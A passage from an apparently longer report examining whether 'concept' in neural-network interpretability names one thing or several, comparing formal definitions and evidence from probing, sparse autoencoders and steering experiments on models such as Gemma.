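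Some of this variety is plain ambiguity, and philosophers already have a distinction that removes it. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe, researchers sometimes use "feature" for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the part of the model a vehicle and what it represents its content. In the same way, the written word "dog" has three letters and refers to an animal with four legs. One of the paper's writers, Iwan Williams, had made the point about "feature" a year earlier in an online post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*

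The distinction separates two research questions: what contents a language model represents (for example, whether it represents the person it is talking to) and what form the vehicles take (for example, single neurons or directions across many neurons). Williams and colleagues add, following the philosopher David Chalmers, that talk of "features" hides differences between contents. A network might represent an object, a property or a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and it is unclear how it would build a representation of a fact from representations of objects and properties.

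All four uses of "feature" in Joshi's list refer to vehicles. Symbolic and textual concepts are closer to contents, because people specify them in words before anyone has found a counterpart in the network. A stored prototype is a vehicle, since it is a vector in the network's weights, but it also has a content, which researchers show by displaying the training picture it came from.

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once researchers say whether "concept" means a unit of information or the structure in a model that represents it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, using "concept" for a reusable unit of information and "feature" for a corresponding geometric structure in activation space. They warn that one concept may have several such structures. Researchers have found a direction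 that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### Two, four or twenty features

Even if researchers agree to talk only about vehicles, they may disagree about how many there are. In an example from online discussions of the word "concept", a hypothetical network sorts pictures of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One layer represents the object's colour and shape, and the next uses both to identify the kind of object. Researchers examine the first of these layers with twenty pictures.

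To see how the descriptions compare, let the layer's activation be a pair of numbers, with 1 for red and −1 for blue in the first place, and 1 for cube and −1 for egg in the second. A red cube is then (1, 1). One description uses two features, redness and cubeness:

(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

Another uses four features, one for each kind of object. The red-cube feature is a direction of length 1 that points straight at the red cubes:

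(1, 1) ≈ 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71)

Both descriptions reproduce the activation. The description with two features uses both for every picture, in amounts whose absolute values add up to 2. The description with four features uses only one per picture, in an amount of about 1.41. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few elements in small amounts, so it may settle on four features even if engineers set the network's weights by hand to make it use colour and shape.

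The pictures may also differ in small ways, such as one egg being furry or one cube slightly translucent, and the layer may weakly represent these differences. A dictionary with twenty elements, one for each picture, can reproduce these details exactly while using only one element at a time.

The best description depends on its purpose. Two features match the variables the network computes with. Four features are convenient for testing, because if the network treats all red eggs alike, an engineer can test a few and move on to the next kind of object. Twenty features would suit a network that had memorised its answers, as a language model presumably does with celebrities' birthdays. But the descriptions agree only about the pictures already examined. For a red pyramid, the description based on redness and cubeness suggests that the layer will register the colour, while a list of four kinds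 of object gives no clear prediction.

That seems to favour two features, but here we know the algorithm because the example stipulates it. Researchers seldom know the algorithm a real network uses, even when the network is tiny. For instance, researchers have studied small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They first showed, by checking every possible input, that one layer in effect multiplies pairs of numbers. They later hypothesised that such layers use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 and approximate each square with straight lines. In further work, they then found that the layer was approximating a trigonometric integral.

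Williams and colleagues question the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition", a single correct division into parts. When researchers give a sparse autoencoder a larger dictionary, one element often splits into several more specific ones. This splitting is a defect in the method only if there is one right level of detail, though many researchers treat it as a defect. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

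The comparison with biology fits only some cases. Cells are parts of organs, so a biologist can accept both levels at once. The two-feature and four-feature descriptions, however, are rival accounts of the same layer, and they can lead to different predictions about new inputs.

### Machery's argument rebuilt for interpretability

With this variety as a starting point, someone could construct an argument like Machery's for dropping the word "concept" from interpretability:

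1. In interpretability, a concept is a meaningful unit that researchers use to explain what a network does.
2. Trained networks have such units.
3. Researchers recognise several sorts, including labelled attributes, clusters, stored examples, directions and dictionary elements, and each is a concept in its own right.
4. These sorts have few scientifically important properties in common.
5. So concepts, in interpretability's sense, are not a natural kind.
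6. If a theoretical term fails to pick out a natural kind, researchers should drop it unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
7. The benefits of keeping "concept" do not clearly outweigh the costs.
8. So interpretability researchers should drop "concept" and name each sort of unit separately.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Interpretability researchers have defended some of its steps, but the others are reconstructed from Machery's work on psychology.

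The first step is reconstruction, and it is looser than Machery's because interpretability has no agreed criterion like default use in higher cognition. Some definitions of "concept" don't require the network to use what it represents.

The second step has good support, since researchers can change a model's behaviour in predictable ways by altering its activations. But they can't assume that everything their methods find is such a unit. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the elements sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal role.

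Both Poeta and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues supply the list in the third step, but neither group uses it to argue against the word "concept". Poeta's group also defends part of the claim that each sort is a concept in its own right, by explaining why prototypes count as concepts.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is also mostly reconstruction. The best evidence for this step is that success by one standard often fails to carry over to another. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a linear probe reads a property off a network's activations very accurately, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the network's behaviour. A researcher who learns that something is a feature in the sense that a probe can read it therefore can't infer much about what steering with it will do.

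However, the distinction between vehicles and contents weakens this step. A labelled attribute and a direction have little in common, but a vehicle need not resemble its content, just as the word "dog" does not resemble a dog. Vehicles should be compared with other vehicles, and these are more alike than the list suggests. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis of activation space. A dictionary element is also a direction, found by a particular method, and the nodes of a circuit are often dictionary elements. Three of Joshi's four uses of "feature" therefore refer to directions, and the fourth often does. An opponent could say that directions are the natural kind and that the rest are ways of finding or naming them. Whether this works depends on how much of what networks represent takes the form of directions.

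The natural-kind test in the sixth step is Machery's own principle, and no one in these debates applies it to interpretability. The seventh step has some support from Joshi and colleagues, who say that when papers use "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" for different quantities, readers can't easily compare the results, and evidence for one claim ends up being used to support another. Their complaint is more specific than Machery's suggestion that the word "concept" encourages psychologists to look for a unified theory. It supports dropping the word only if clearer usage would not solve the problem.

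None of these researchers accepts the conclusion. Poeta's group keeps "concept" as a general term for four named types. Williams's group wants researchers to say whether they mean a vehicle or its content, and Joshi's wants them to say exactly which quantity a claim is about. They are closer to Weiskopf, who keeps the word but has his own list of what it covers, including prototypes, causal models, and some perceptual and linguistic representations.

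Several writers have connected AI with the psychology of concepts in other ways. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) cites Machery and applies the heterogeneity hypothesis to cognitive architectures, which are systems that engineers design to model the mind. *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (2019) adds theory-like knowledge to one such system, which already had prototypes and exemplars. But engineers decide in advance what these systems store, so studying them doesn't show what a trained network has learned. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tests trained networks, but only against Fodor's criteria for what counts as a concept. The closest in spirit to this report is *What Is a Concept?*, an online survey of philosophical and psychological theories. A planned sequel will address whether the representations that networks learn are concepts in any of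 the senses it covers.

### The types do not line up with psychology's

Machery's evidence concerns prototypes, exemplars and theories. These don't match the types of concept in interpretability, even where the two fields use the same word.

A psychologist's prototype may match nothing the person has encountered. The prototype of Medin and Schaffer's category A, 1111, was not one of the nine training cards. In Poeta's sense, a prototype must be a training sample or part of one, so 1111 could not be a prototype. The best candidates would be the cards 1110, 1011, 1101 and 0111, each of which differs from 1111 in one place. A psychologist would call stored information about any of these an exemplar. Lee and colleagues describe networks with stored prototypes as doing "case-based reasoning", which also sounds more like an exemplar theory. But exemplar theorists usually suppose that people store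 many examples of a category, not a few chosen to represent it, so the match is imperfect.

The shared word can mislead researchers. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining models of tabular data, recommends showing users actual data points as prototypes and appeals to Rosch's theory of categorisation in support. It describes Rosch as holding that people compare things with a "mental centroid", which it also calls a "representative exemplar". But a centroid is an average, and often no member of the category matches it exactly. Evidence that people store averages therefore doesn't show that real examples are a good way to explain a model, though they may be.

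The nearest thing in interpretability to a psychologist's prototype is probably the centre of a cluster, or the average activation for a class of pictures. Nothing in Poeta's list corresponds to a theory in the psychologists' sense, which consists largely of relations between concepts. Lee and colleagues note that the concepts in this research have so far been only vaguely related to each other. Some newer concept bottleneck models come a little closer to a theory because they learn how their attributes depend on one another.

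The psychologists' types and Poeta's also differ in what they are about. A person's prototype, exemplars and theory of birds are all bodies of information about birds. A beak or a patch of green feathers is one property that a network might use to recognise a bird, and a psychologist would treat it as part of the concept. So experiments on how people store knowledge of whole categories can't show that Poeta's four types are different kinds of thing.

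### Variety in usage and variety in the model

Machery's heterogeneity hypothesis is about what is in people's minds, while the lists by Poeta et al. and Joshi et al. are about what researchers do. Researchers can have many notions of something that is itself uniform.

Suppose a network represents reddish breasts only as a single direction. Researchers could label pictures "red breast", train a probe on the labels, cluster the activations and train a sparse autoencoder. If all of this worked, they would have a label, a probe's direction, a cluster and a dictionary element that all correspond to the same direction in the network. The field would have several notions of a concept while the network had one kind of representation. Conversely, if every researcher used linear probes, the field would have a single notion, but the network might still represent some things as directions and others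 in a different form.

Psychology had the same gap. It had prototype theories, exemplar theories and theory theories, but this did not show that people have three kinds of concept, because two of the theories could simply have been wrong. Machery tried to supply the missing evidence with experiments, such as those in which people's stored knowledge leads them towards two different answers. To reach his conclusion, an interpretability researcher would need comparable evidence from inside networks, which a survey of terminology can't provide. The eggs and cubes example illustrates the problem, since descriptions with two, four and twenty features all fit one layer with one algorithm.

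The several-notions view can survive this objection because it doesn't have to rest on natural kinds. Suppose again that the network has only one kind of representation. A researcher who says "the model has a concept of red breasts" might mean that the model's labels agree with people's, that a probe can read the property off the activations, that one dictionary element responds to it, or that changing the activations along some direction changes the answer. Each of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different test. If the word "concept" covers all of them, a reader can't tell which test the model has passed. Separate names would make that clear, however the model works inside.

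This argument is more modest than Machery's, and a better one for interpretability as things stand, because it relies on undisputed facts about the tests. It assumes, however, that different tests call for different notions. But doctors can diagnose one disease from a blood test, a scan or symptoms without concluding that there are three diseases. Someone who wants a single definition of "concept" can likewise say that labels, probes and steering are different sources of evidence about one thing.

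## The case for one definition of concept in interpretability

The medical comparison works only if there is one disease. If labels, probes and steering are all evidence of the same thing, researchers need to define that thing. Several groups have tried, mostly with mathematics.

### What a shared definition would make possible

Methods are hard to compare without a shared definition. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) complained that researchers were obtaining concepts by "mutually incompatible strategies" because nobody had agreed on what makes a concept interpretable. Some built networks whose concepts had to resemble training examples, some allowed only a few concepts to be active at once, and some trained on labels. The usual measure of success, agreement with labels, misses a fault called leakage, in which a network's "beak" score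 also carries information about, say, wing colour. Barez and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty in comparing improvements in sparse autoencoders with improvements in circuits. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations and how few elements they use, but judge circuits by other standards, such as faithfulness.

Guarantees about a model also require a definition of "concept". A regulator might want proof that a bank's model bases its decisions only on permitted concepts, but nobody can prove this without saying what counts as using a concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) calls current interpretability research "fundamentally ill-posed", partly because the field has no agreed definition of interpretability. The paper's own definition relies on a definition of "concept".

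A definition can also settle disputes. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic, meaning it represents several unrelated concepts. The interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argues that it detects a single shape that cats and cars share. Experiments can show which pictures activate the neuron, but whether it represents one concept or two also depends on what counts as a concept.

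Machery saw similar problems in psychology and recommended dropping the word "concept". Advocates of a single definition in interpretability want to keep the word and standardize its meaning. Their position is somewhat easier than the psychologists' was, because they can propose a standard and see whether it is useful, without having to discover one structure behind everything people call a concept.

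### Concepts as matched pairs

Barbiero and colleagues start from the two ways of explaining "red", which are to say the word and to point to red things. They define a concept as a set of descriptions and a set of objects that fix each other. The mathematics comes from formal concept analysis, which studies tables of objects and their attributes, such as this one:

| | feathers | flies | wings |
|---|---|---|---|
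| robin | yes | yes | yes |
| penguin | yes | no | yes |
| bat | no | yes | yes |

Let β be the function that takes a set of descriptions and returns every object that satisfies all of them. Let γ take a set of objects and return every description that is true of all of them. A set of descriptions T and a set of objects M form a concept when β(T) = M and γ(M) = T. Starting from "feathers" gives:

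β({feathers}) = {robin, penguin}

γ({robin, penguin}) = {feathers, wings}

β({feathers, wings}) = {robin, penguin}

The pair is now stable, so "feathers, wings" and "robin, penguin" together form a concept. "Feathers" alone cannot be half of such a pair, because everything in the table with feathers also has wings.

The table contains three other concepts. "Wings" goes with all three animals, "flies, wings" with the robin and the bat, and all three descriptions together with the robin. No concept covers only the penguin, because every description true of it is also true of the robin. Adding a "swims" column true only of the penguin would create one. Which concepts exist therefore depends on the chosen descriptions and objects.

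A network rarely determines with certainty that a description applies, so Barbiero and colleagues also allow membership to be a probability. For example, a picture might belong to "red" with probability 0.9, which is the kind of score a concept bottleneck model computes.

The definition also gives a test for translations between a model's terms and a person's. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not. A model is then interpretable to a person if translating the model's answer always gives the same result as translating its inputs and having the person work out the answer.

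Checking this for every possible input is impossible in practice. Black-and-white pictures of just 10 by 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues prove that far fewer checks are enough exactly when a small set of concepts keeps all the information relevant to the task and every translation is sound. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have only 1,024 combinations to check.

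A definition makes this sort of guarantee possible, but only if the translation is sound, which requires that the network's "feathers" apply to the same pictures as the person's. Establishing that for every possible picture would be as hopeless as the original task.

A model can also give correct answers with its concepts swapped. Suppose a network has to say whether an animal both flies and has feathers. It could label flying as "feathers" and feathers as "flying" and still answer correctly for the robin, the penguin and the bat. Barbiero and colleagues call such cases reasoning shortcuts and conclude that researchers need extra information to choose the right translation.

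The proposal has since grown into a larger programme. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) include the matching of descriptions and objects among four conditions that they hope will let people check models against safety standards. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) includes concept alignment among three requirements for an interpretable model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that the four-condition approach does not explain how breaking a condition would make an existing method fail. It adds that researchers who favour structure people find natural may overlook other structure that affects the model's behaviour.

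### Concepts as sets of data points

A different definition starts from the way researchers interpret an element of a sparse autoencoder, which is to look at the inputs that activate it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, therefore define a concept as a set of data points, namely the activations that the inputs produce. A person's concept of robins corresponds to the set of robin pictures, and each dictionary element has a concept of its own, the set of inputs that activate it. Learning a concept means matching the two sets. The match can have three strengths:

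- **Detection:** the element is active on every member of the concept, but may be active on other things too.
- **Separation:** the element is active on every member of the concept and on nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation:** the region where the element is active also fits the concept closely in the rest of activation space, where there are no data.

A group of elements can also match a concept jointly, if the group counts as active only when all its elements are.

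Suppose an activation is a single number for brightness, and the data consist of black objects at 1, grey objects at 2 and white objects at 3. An element that is active above 1.5 detects grey, but it is also active on white. If a second element is active below 2.5, the pair separates grey from black and white, because both elements are active only on the grey objects. Both would also be active at 2.4, where there are no data, so boundaries at 1.9 and 2.1 would approximate grey more closely.

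No group of such elements can separate "black or white" from grey. Each element is active on everything to one side of its boundary, so a group that is active at both 1 and 3 must also be active at 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of these results for ReLU sparse autoencoders, a common type. Their proofs use the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between any two places in it. Leaving aside some details about boundaries, one element can separate a concept exactly when the concept's hull does not overlap the hull of everything else. A group can do so exactly when the concept's hull contains none of the other data. A group can approximate a concept as closely as one likes only if the concept fills a region without holes or dents. These results concern what suitable elements could do, and training may not find them.

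They also prove a limit on the number of concepts a dictionary can separate. If each concept needs its own element, 100 elements can separate at most 100 concepts. If concepts can also use pairs of elements, the limit rises to 100 + 4,950 = 5,050.

In experiments on trained dictionaries, a group of elements can match a concept much better than any single element. Zhang and colleagues scored each match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the element or group picks out most of a concept's examples and little else. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, the best single element scored 0.405 and the best group of seven scored 0.887.

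Zhang and colleagues also studied 36 sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the most selective element that was active on at least 70% of the words and word fragments beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these elements closely matched the letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and the elements generally seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start". Defining concepts as sets lets researchers measure such near misses, which they could easily overlook if they looked only at the strongest examples.

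The definition also allows both Cammarata and his opponents to be right about the cat-and-car neuron. The inputs that activate it form one concept under this definition, and the neuron is polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary that includes "cat" and "car" but has no word for the shape they share.

### Concept cones

Concept bottleneck models start from labels, and sparse autoencoders find their elements without them. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that the two do not differ in kind. Both learn a dictionary of directions and assign each picture a score for every direction. The scores are never negative, so the vectors that a dictionary can build form a cone:

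C = all vectors a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ in which no aᵢ is negative

A concept direction learned by one method can be recovered from another method's dictionary if it lies in that dictionary's cone, the set of all sums of its directions with nonnegative weights. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) combine to give (3, 1), because 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1). They cannot give (0, 1), which would require a weight of −1 on (1, 0).

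On this view, supervised and unsupervised methods are different ways of choosing a cone. A bottleneck model learns one that helps it predict the labels and the final answer, while a sparse autoencoder learns one that reconstructs the activations well. Clustering also learns a cone, but uses exactly one direction for each activation.

Rocchi and colleagues use bottleneck models as a partial check on sparse autoencoders. They don't expect the two dictionaries to match, since a sparse autoencoder should find many things that nobody has labelled. But they take it as a sign that the autoencoder's dictionary is meaningful if a few of its elements can rebuild a labelled concept's direction.

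Rocchi and colleagues' control experiment shows that being inside the cone is not enough to establish that two methods agree. They compared trained sparse autoencoders with randomly initialised ones on three image networks and two sets of pictures. In all six comparisons, the random autoencoder's cone covered more of the labelled directions. In one comparison, coverage was 0.01 for the trained autoencoder and 0.91 for the random one. The trained autoencoders did better on the other measures. In the same comparison, the trained autoencoder's activations accounted for 76% of the variation in the bottleneck model's concept scores, against 20% for the random one. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is sufficient, so they still need several tests of agreement even though they have one framework for concepts.

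The two kinds of method also differ more than their shared formula suggests. A standard bottleneck model uses its directions only to compute scores for the classifier. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it never adds the directions together, so its cone is a construction researchers use for comparison, not part of the model's computation.

### A definition in words

Barez and colleagues define a concept much more broadly, as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can be identified in different contexts. The word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river depending on the sentence, but the concept of a financial institution stays much the same across sentences. People need not have a word for a concept, so a network may have concepts that nobody can name.

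This definition includes no test for whether two units are distinct. In the earlier example of cubes and eggs, redness is reusable because it applies to both shapes. But being a red cube is also reusable, since many different pictures show red cubes. The definition therefore gives no reason to count two features rather than four. It also doesn't settle the case of the cat-and-car neuron, because "cat", "car" and their common shape could all be concepts.

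### Whether the definitions cover the rival uses

Barez's definition is broad enough to cover labels, clusters, directions and dictionary elements. The mathematical definitions also cover more than they may seem to. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) shows how to get from directions to matched pairs by giving each direction a threshold. If "red breast" applies whenever an activation's score along a direction exceeds the threshold, the direction becomes a column in a table like the one for the robin, penguin and bat. Zhang and colleagues turn dictionary elements into columns in the same way. The cone framework even covers textual concepts, because some bottleneck models use the vectors for textual phrases as directions.

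Each conversion loses something. A threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, but researchers who steer a model need to choose how much of a direction to add. Stored examples also fit badly, because a stored picture of a hooked beak becomes a set only when someone decides how similar a new picture has to be to belong.

More seriously, none of the four definitions requires a concept to affect what the network does. Barez and colleagues require only features to be causally relevant, so they need a second notion to cover what researchers want to know when they steer a model.

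The definitions also disagree. In the original table, the set containing only the penguin is a concept for Zhang and colleagues, who count any set as a concept, but not for Barbiero and colleagues, because no descriptions pick it out. If the field adopted either definition, it would contradict the other group about which sets are concepts.

### The same items, represented differently

Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, every robin is on a lawn and no other bird is. One dictionary element might respond to the robin's breast and another to the grass. Both would be active on exactly the same pictures, but only the first would be active on a new photograph of a robin in snow.

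If concepts are sets of data points, the two elements have the same concept in this collection. Zhang and colleagues can try to tell them apart by approximation, since the regions where they are active may differ in areas that contain no data. The result will depend on how much weight researchers give to those empty areas.

Although matched pairs include descriptions, they don't separate "reddish breast" from "on a lawn", because both are true of every robin picture in the collection. The two descriptions end up in the same pair, just as "feathers" and "wings" did. Adding the picture of the robin in snow separates them. This remedy is useful because researchers then know what sort of picture to look for, but such a picture doesn't always exist. Every polygon with three sides has three corners, so no picture could separate those two descriptions, even though a network might count sides in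 one place and corners in another.

Comparing directions works better here, because the two robin elements may point in different directions even though they are active on the same pictures. Rocchi and colleagues measure the two kinds of similarity separately. But comparing whole cones hides other differences. In the layer that represents cubes and eggs, one dictionary could have directions for red, blue, cube and egg, and another could have one for each of the four kinds of object. Both can build every vector in the plane, so their cones are identical, and comparing them doesn't show which variables the layer computes with.

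This matters for Machery's question because a person's prototype, exemplars and theory of dogs may all be about the same animals. If a concept is just the set of things it applies to, they are one concept by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. A defender of a single definition can reply that they are different representations of one concept, much as Edwards says about people. That is a reasonable way to talk, but the field would then need to distinguish clearly between kinds of representation as well as define "concept".

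### Whether the shared traits are only stipulated

Machery does not count the traits that define concepts as discoveries about them, and his complaint applies to these proposals too. If researchers have decided to use "concept" only for matched pairs, or only for sets, the fact that every concept has that form is not a discovery. Some of the mathematics also applies far outside interpretability. Adding a description can never enlarge the set of objects that satisfy all the descriptions, and this is also true of a table of customers and their purchases. Danks's unification of the psychological theories faced a similar objection.

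A good definition has consequences that are not obvious from its wording. Nothing in the idea of a set suggests that ReLU elements can separate grey but not "black or white". Zhang and colleagues could not have predicted from any definition that so few elements in Gemma would match a letter. They also found that sparse autoencoders rarely preserve the way human concepts nest. Every word that begins with "st" also begins with "s", but fewer than 1% of about 58,000 such nested pairs remained nested between the corresponding elements.

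These are real findings, but they concern sparse autoencoders, not concepts in general. The convex-hull results do not hold even for all sparse autoencoders. In a Top-K autoencoder, only a fixed number of the strongest elements can be active at once, so whether one is active depends on how strong the others are. A single Top-K element can therefore match a concept that would take several ReLU elements. Rocchi and colleagues' findings are also about particular methods and models. For example, they found that the last stage of one image network matches labelled concepts best. Machery says much the same about generalisations in psychology.

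Barez's definition does worst on this test because we can infer very little else about something from knowing that it is a reusable unit of information. The definition still helps researchers distinguish concepts from the structures that represent them, so it is useful for describing the subject but not for explaining what networks do.

A defender of one definition could also reject the demand that "concept" name a natural kind. Engineers standardised screw threads so that one company's bolts would fit another's nuts, not because all threads of the same pitch share hidden properties. A standard definition of "concept" might similarly let researchers combine proofs and compare results. This is a better defence than claiming that the definitions have found what all concepts have in common. But engineers have many thread standards for different purposes, and they avoid confusion by saying which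 one they are using. Barbiero and colleagues themselves say that their definition of interpretability is "not universal".

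## Do different methods find the same concept in a model?

When a probe, a dictionary element and a steering experiment point to different parts of a network, the methods may all be measuring the same thing poorly, and a single definition of "concept" could still describe it. Or each method may be measuring something different and measuring it well, in which case the field needs several notions of "concept". Similarly, if a blood test and a scan often disagree about who has a disease, one of the tests may be unreliable, or doctors may have given one name to two diseases.

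### Reading a property and controlling an answer

A constructed example shows what several targets would look like. Suppose one layer of a bird-naming network has two units, each with a value of 1 or −1, and a researcher has 100 labelled pictures. Unit 1 is 1 exactly when the bird has a reddish breast, so it matches the labels on all 100 pictures, while unit 2 matches them on 90. The network answers "robin" whenever unit 2 is 1, and nothing later in the network uses unit 1.

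The best probe relies on unit 1, because that unit predicts the labels perfectly. But flipping the sign of unit 1 changes none of the answers, while flipping unit 2 changes all 100. Both experiments are correct, because unit 1 is the better record of the breast's colour and unit 2 controls the answer.

Poor instruments could produce a similar puzzle. Suppose the network has only unit 2, which registers reddish breasts perfectly, but careless annotators mislabelled ten of the pictures. Unit 2 would again match only 90 labels, and the researcher might look for a better unit. Correcting the labels would end the search, whereas in the original example, better labels and more pictures would only strengthen the case for unit 1. So one way to tell the two readings apart is to improve the instruments and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

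In real models too, a method can be good at reading a concept but poor at controlling it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on Google's open language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, it used 72 responses that include the concept, written by another language model, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma. It then tested how well each method detected the concept in new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

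To test steering, Wu and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations towards the concept while it answered general instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

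| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder element chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder element chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe detects concepts about as well as the difference between averages does, but its steering score is less than half as high. When Wu and colleagues chose the autoencoder elements that best detected a concept, detection improved greatly and steering got slightly worse.

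A single property can have different best directions for reading it from a model's activations and for steering the model. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, s + n and n, where s is 1 for a reddish breast and 0 otherwise, and n is the brightness of the picture. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). A plain-breasted bird in a picture with brightness 3 has the activation (3, 3). Adding (1, 0) gives (4, 3), exactly what the network would compute for a reddish breast in the same light. Adding the probe's direction gives (4, 2), which no picture would produce, because s would have to be 2. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to detect an element and another to write it back into the activation. They expect the second set to represent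 the concept more cleanly.

The best direction for reading also depends on the data. If the researcher took every picture in the same light, the probe could use (1, 0). *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted directions for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", in one scene-recognition network, using two different collections of labelled pictures. The directions generally read their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

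Ramaswamy and colleagues also named 123 of the network's neurons twice, once with each collection, and 60 of them got very different names. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. The network and the method were the same both times, so a disagreement of this size is not enough to show that the field has two notions of concept.

ReFT-r1's good results on both tests don't prove that there is a single target, because training for both tasks can produce one direction that does both even if separate units are responsible. In the two-unit network, a direction with a weight of 1 on unit 1 and 0.5 on unit 2 would do this. Its score always has the same sign as unit 1, so that sign gives the breast's colour perfectly. Adding enough of the direction also moves unit 2 from −1 to 1, which changes the answer.

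Some of the low steering scores clearly reflect poor methods. A vector trained only to make Gemma write about the concept scored 0.026, the worst of all the methods, even though other directions in the same layers steered much better.

### Elements that follow the input and elements that affect the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested whether the sparse autoencoder elements useful for reading a model's activations differ from those useful for controlling its output. A language model's final step turns an activation into a score for every possible next word or word fragment. They applied this step directly to each element's direction and listed the 20 words or fragments with the highest scores.

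An element's input score is the proportion of its most activating words that appear on this list. To find its output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the element. The score is roughly how much more probable the top word on the list became.

They scored 100 random elements from every layer of the two Gemma models. Elements in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Few elements scored high on both.

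For example, an element in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it, Gemma repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An element in layer 22 promotes "hair", and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences that mention hair. The few elements that scored high on both measures often behaved like the one for "primary"; amplifying an element for "contact", for instance, made the model write "lenses".

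One kind of element seems to represent the word the model has just received, and the other the word that should come next. If someone labelled an element of each kind "hair", the label would have two meanings, and better instruments would not remove the difference. However, both scores depend on lists of individual words, so they can miss more abstract concepts, which may be why elements in the middle layers scored low on both.

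Arad and colleagues then returned to the AxBench concepts and discarded elements with output scores below 0.1. In the larger Gemma model, the average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu's group had reported. Arad's group already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so much of the improvement came from something else, perhaps a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Discarding an element also drops its concept from the average, so the higher averages leave out concepts that lacked a good element for steering.

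### Whether better labels close the gap

Wu and colleagues used labels written by a language model, and acknowledged that these labels probably explained some of the weak steering. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced them with the tags that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They took posts from eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, treated every element as a probe for every tag, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum.

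On several forums, steering with these elements scored about as high as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that Wu's group had used as a baseline, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure included a filter based on Arad's output score, but removing it made little difference. So elements that matched a tag well also tended to steer the model towards it, even without being selected for their effect on the output.

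This is good evidence that poor labels caused part of the gap between reading and steering. The tags were also easier concepts, since prompting scored higher with them too. That cannot explain the whole improvement, because steering nearly matched prompting on the judge's rating for including the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, while Wu and colleagues had to find an element for every concept on their list. For example, one element may both detect "baseball" and steer the model towards it, while other concepts have no single element that does either well. That would explain why choosing elements by how well they detected a concept didn't improve steering in AxBench.

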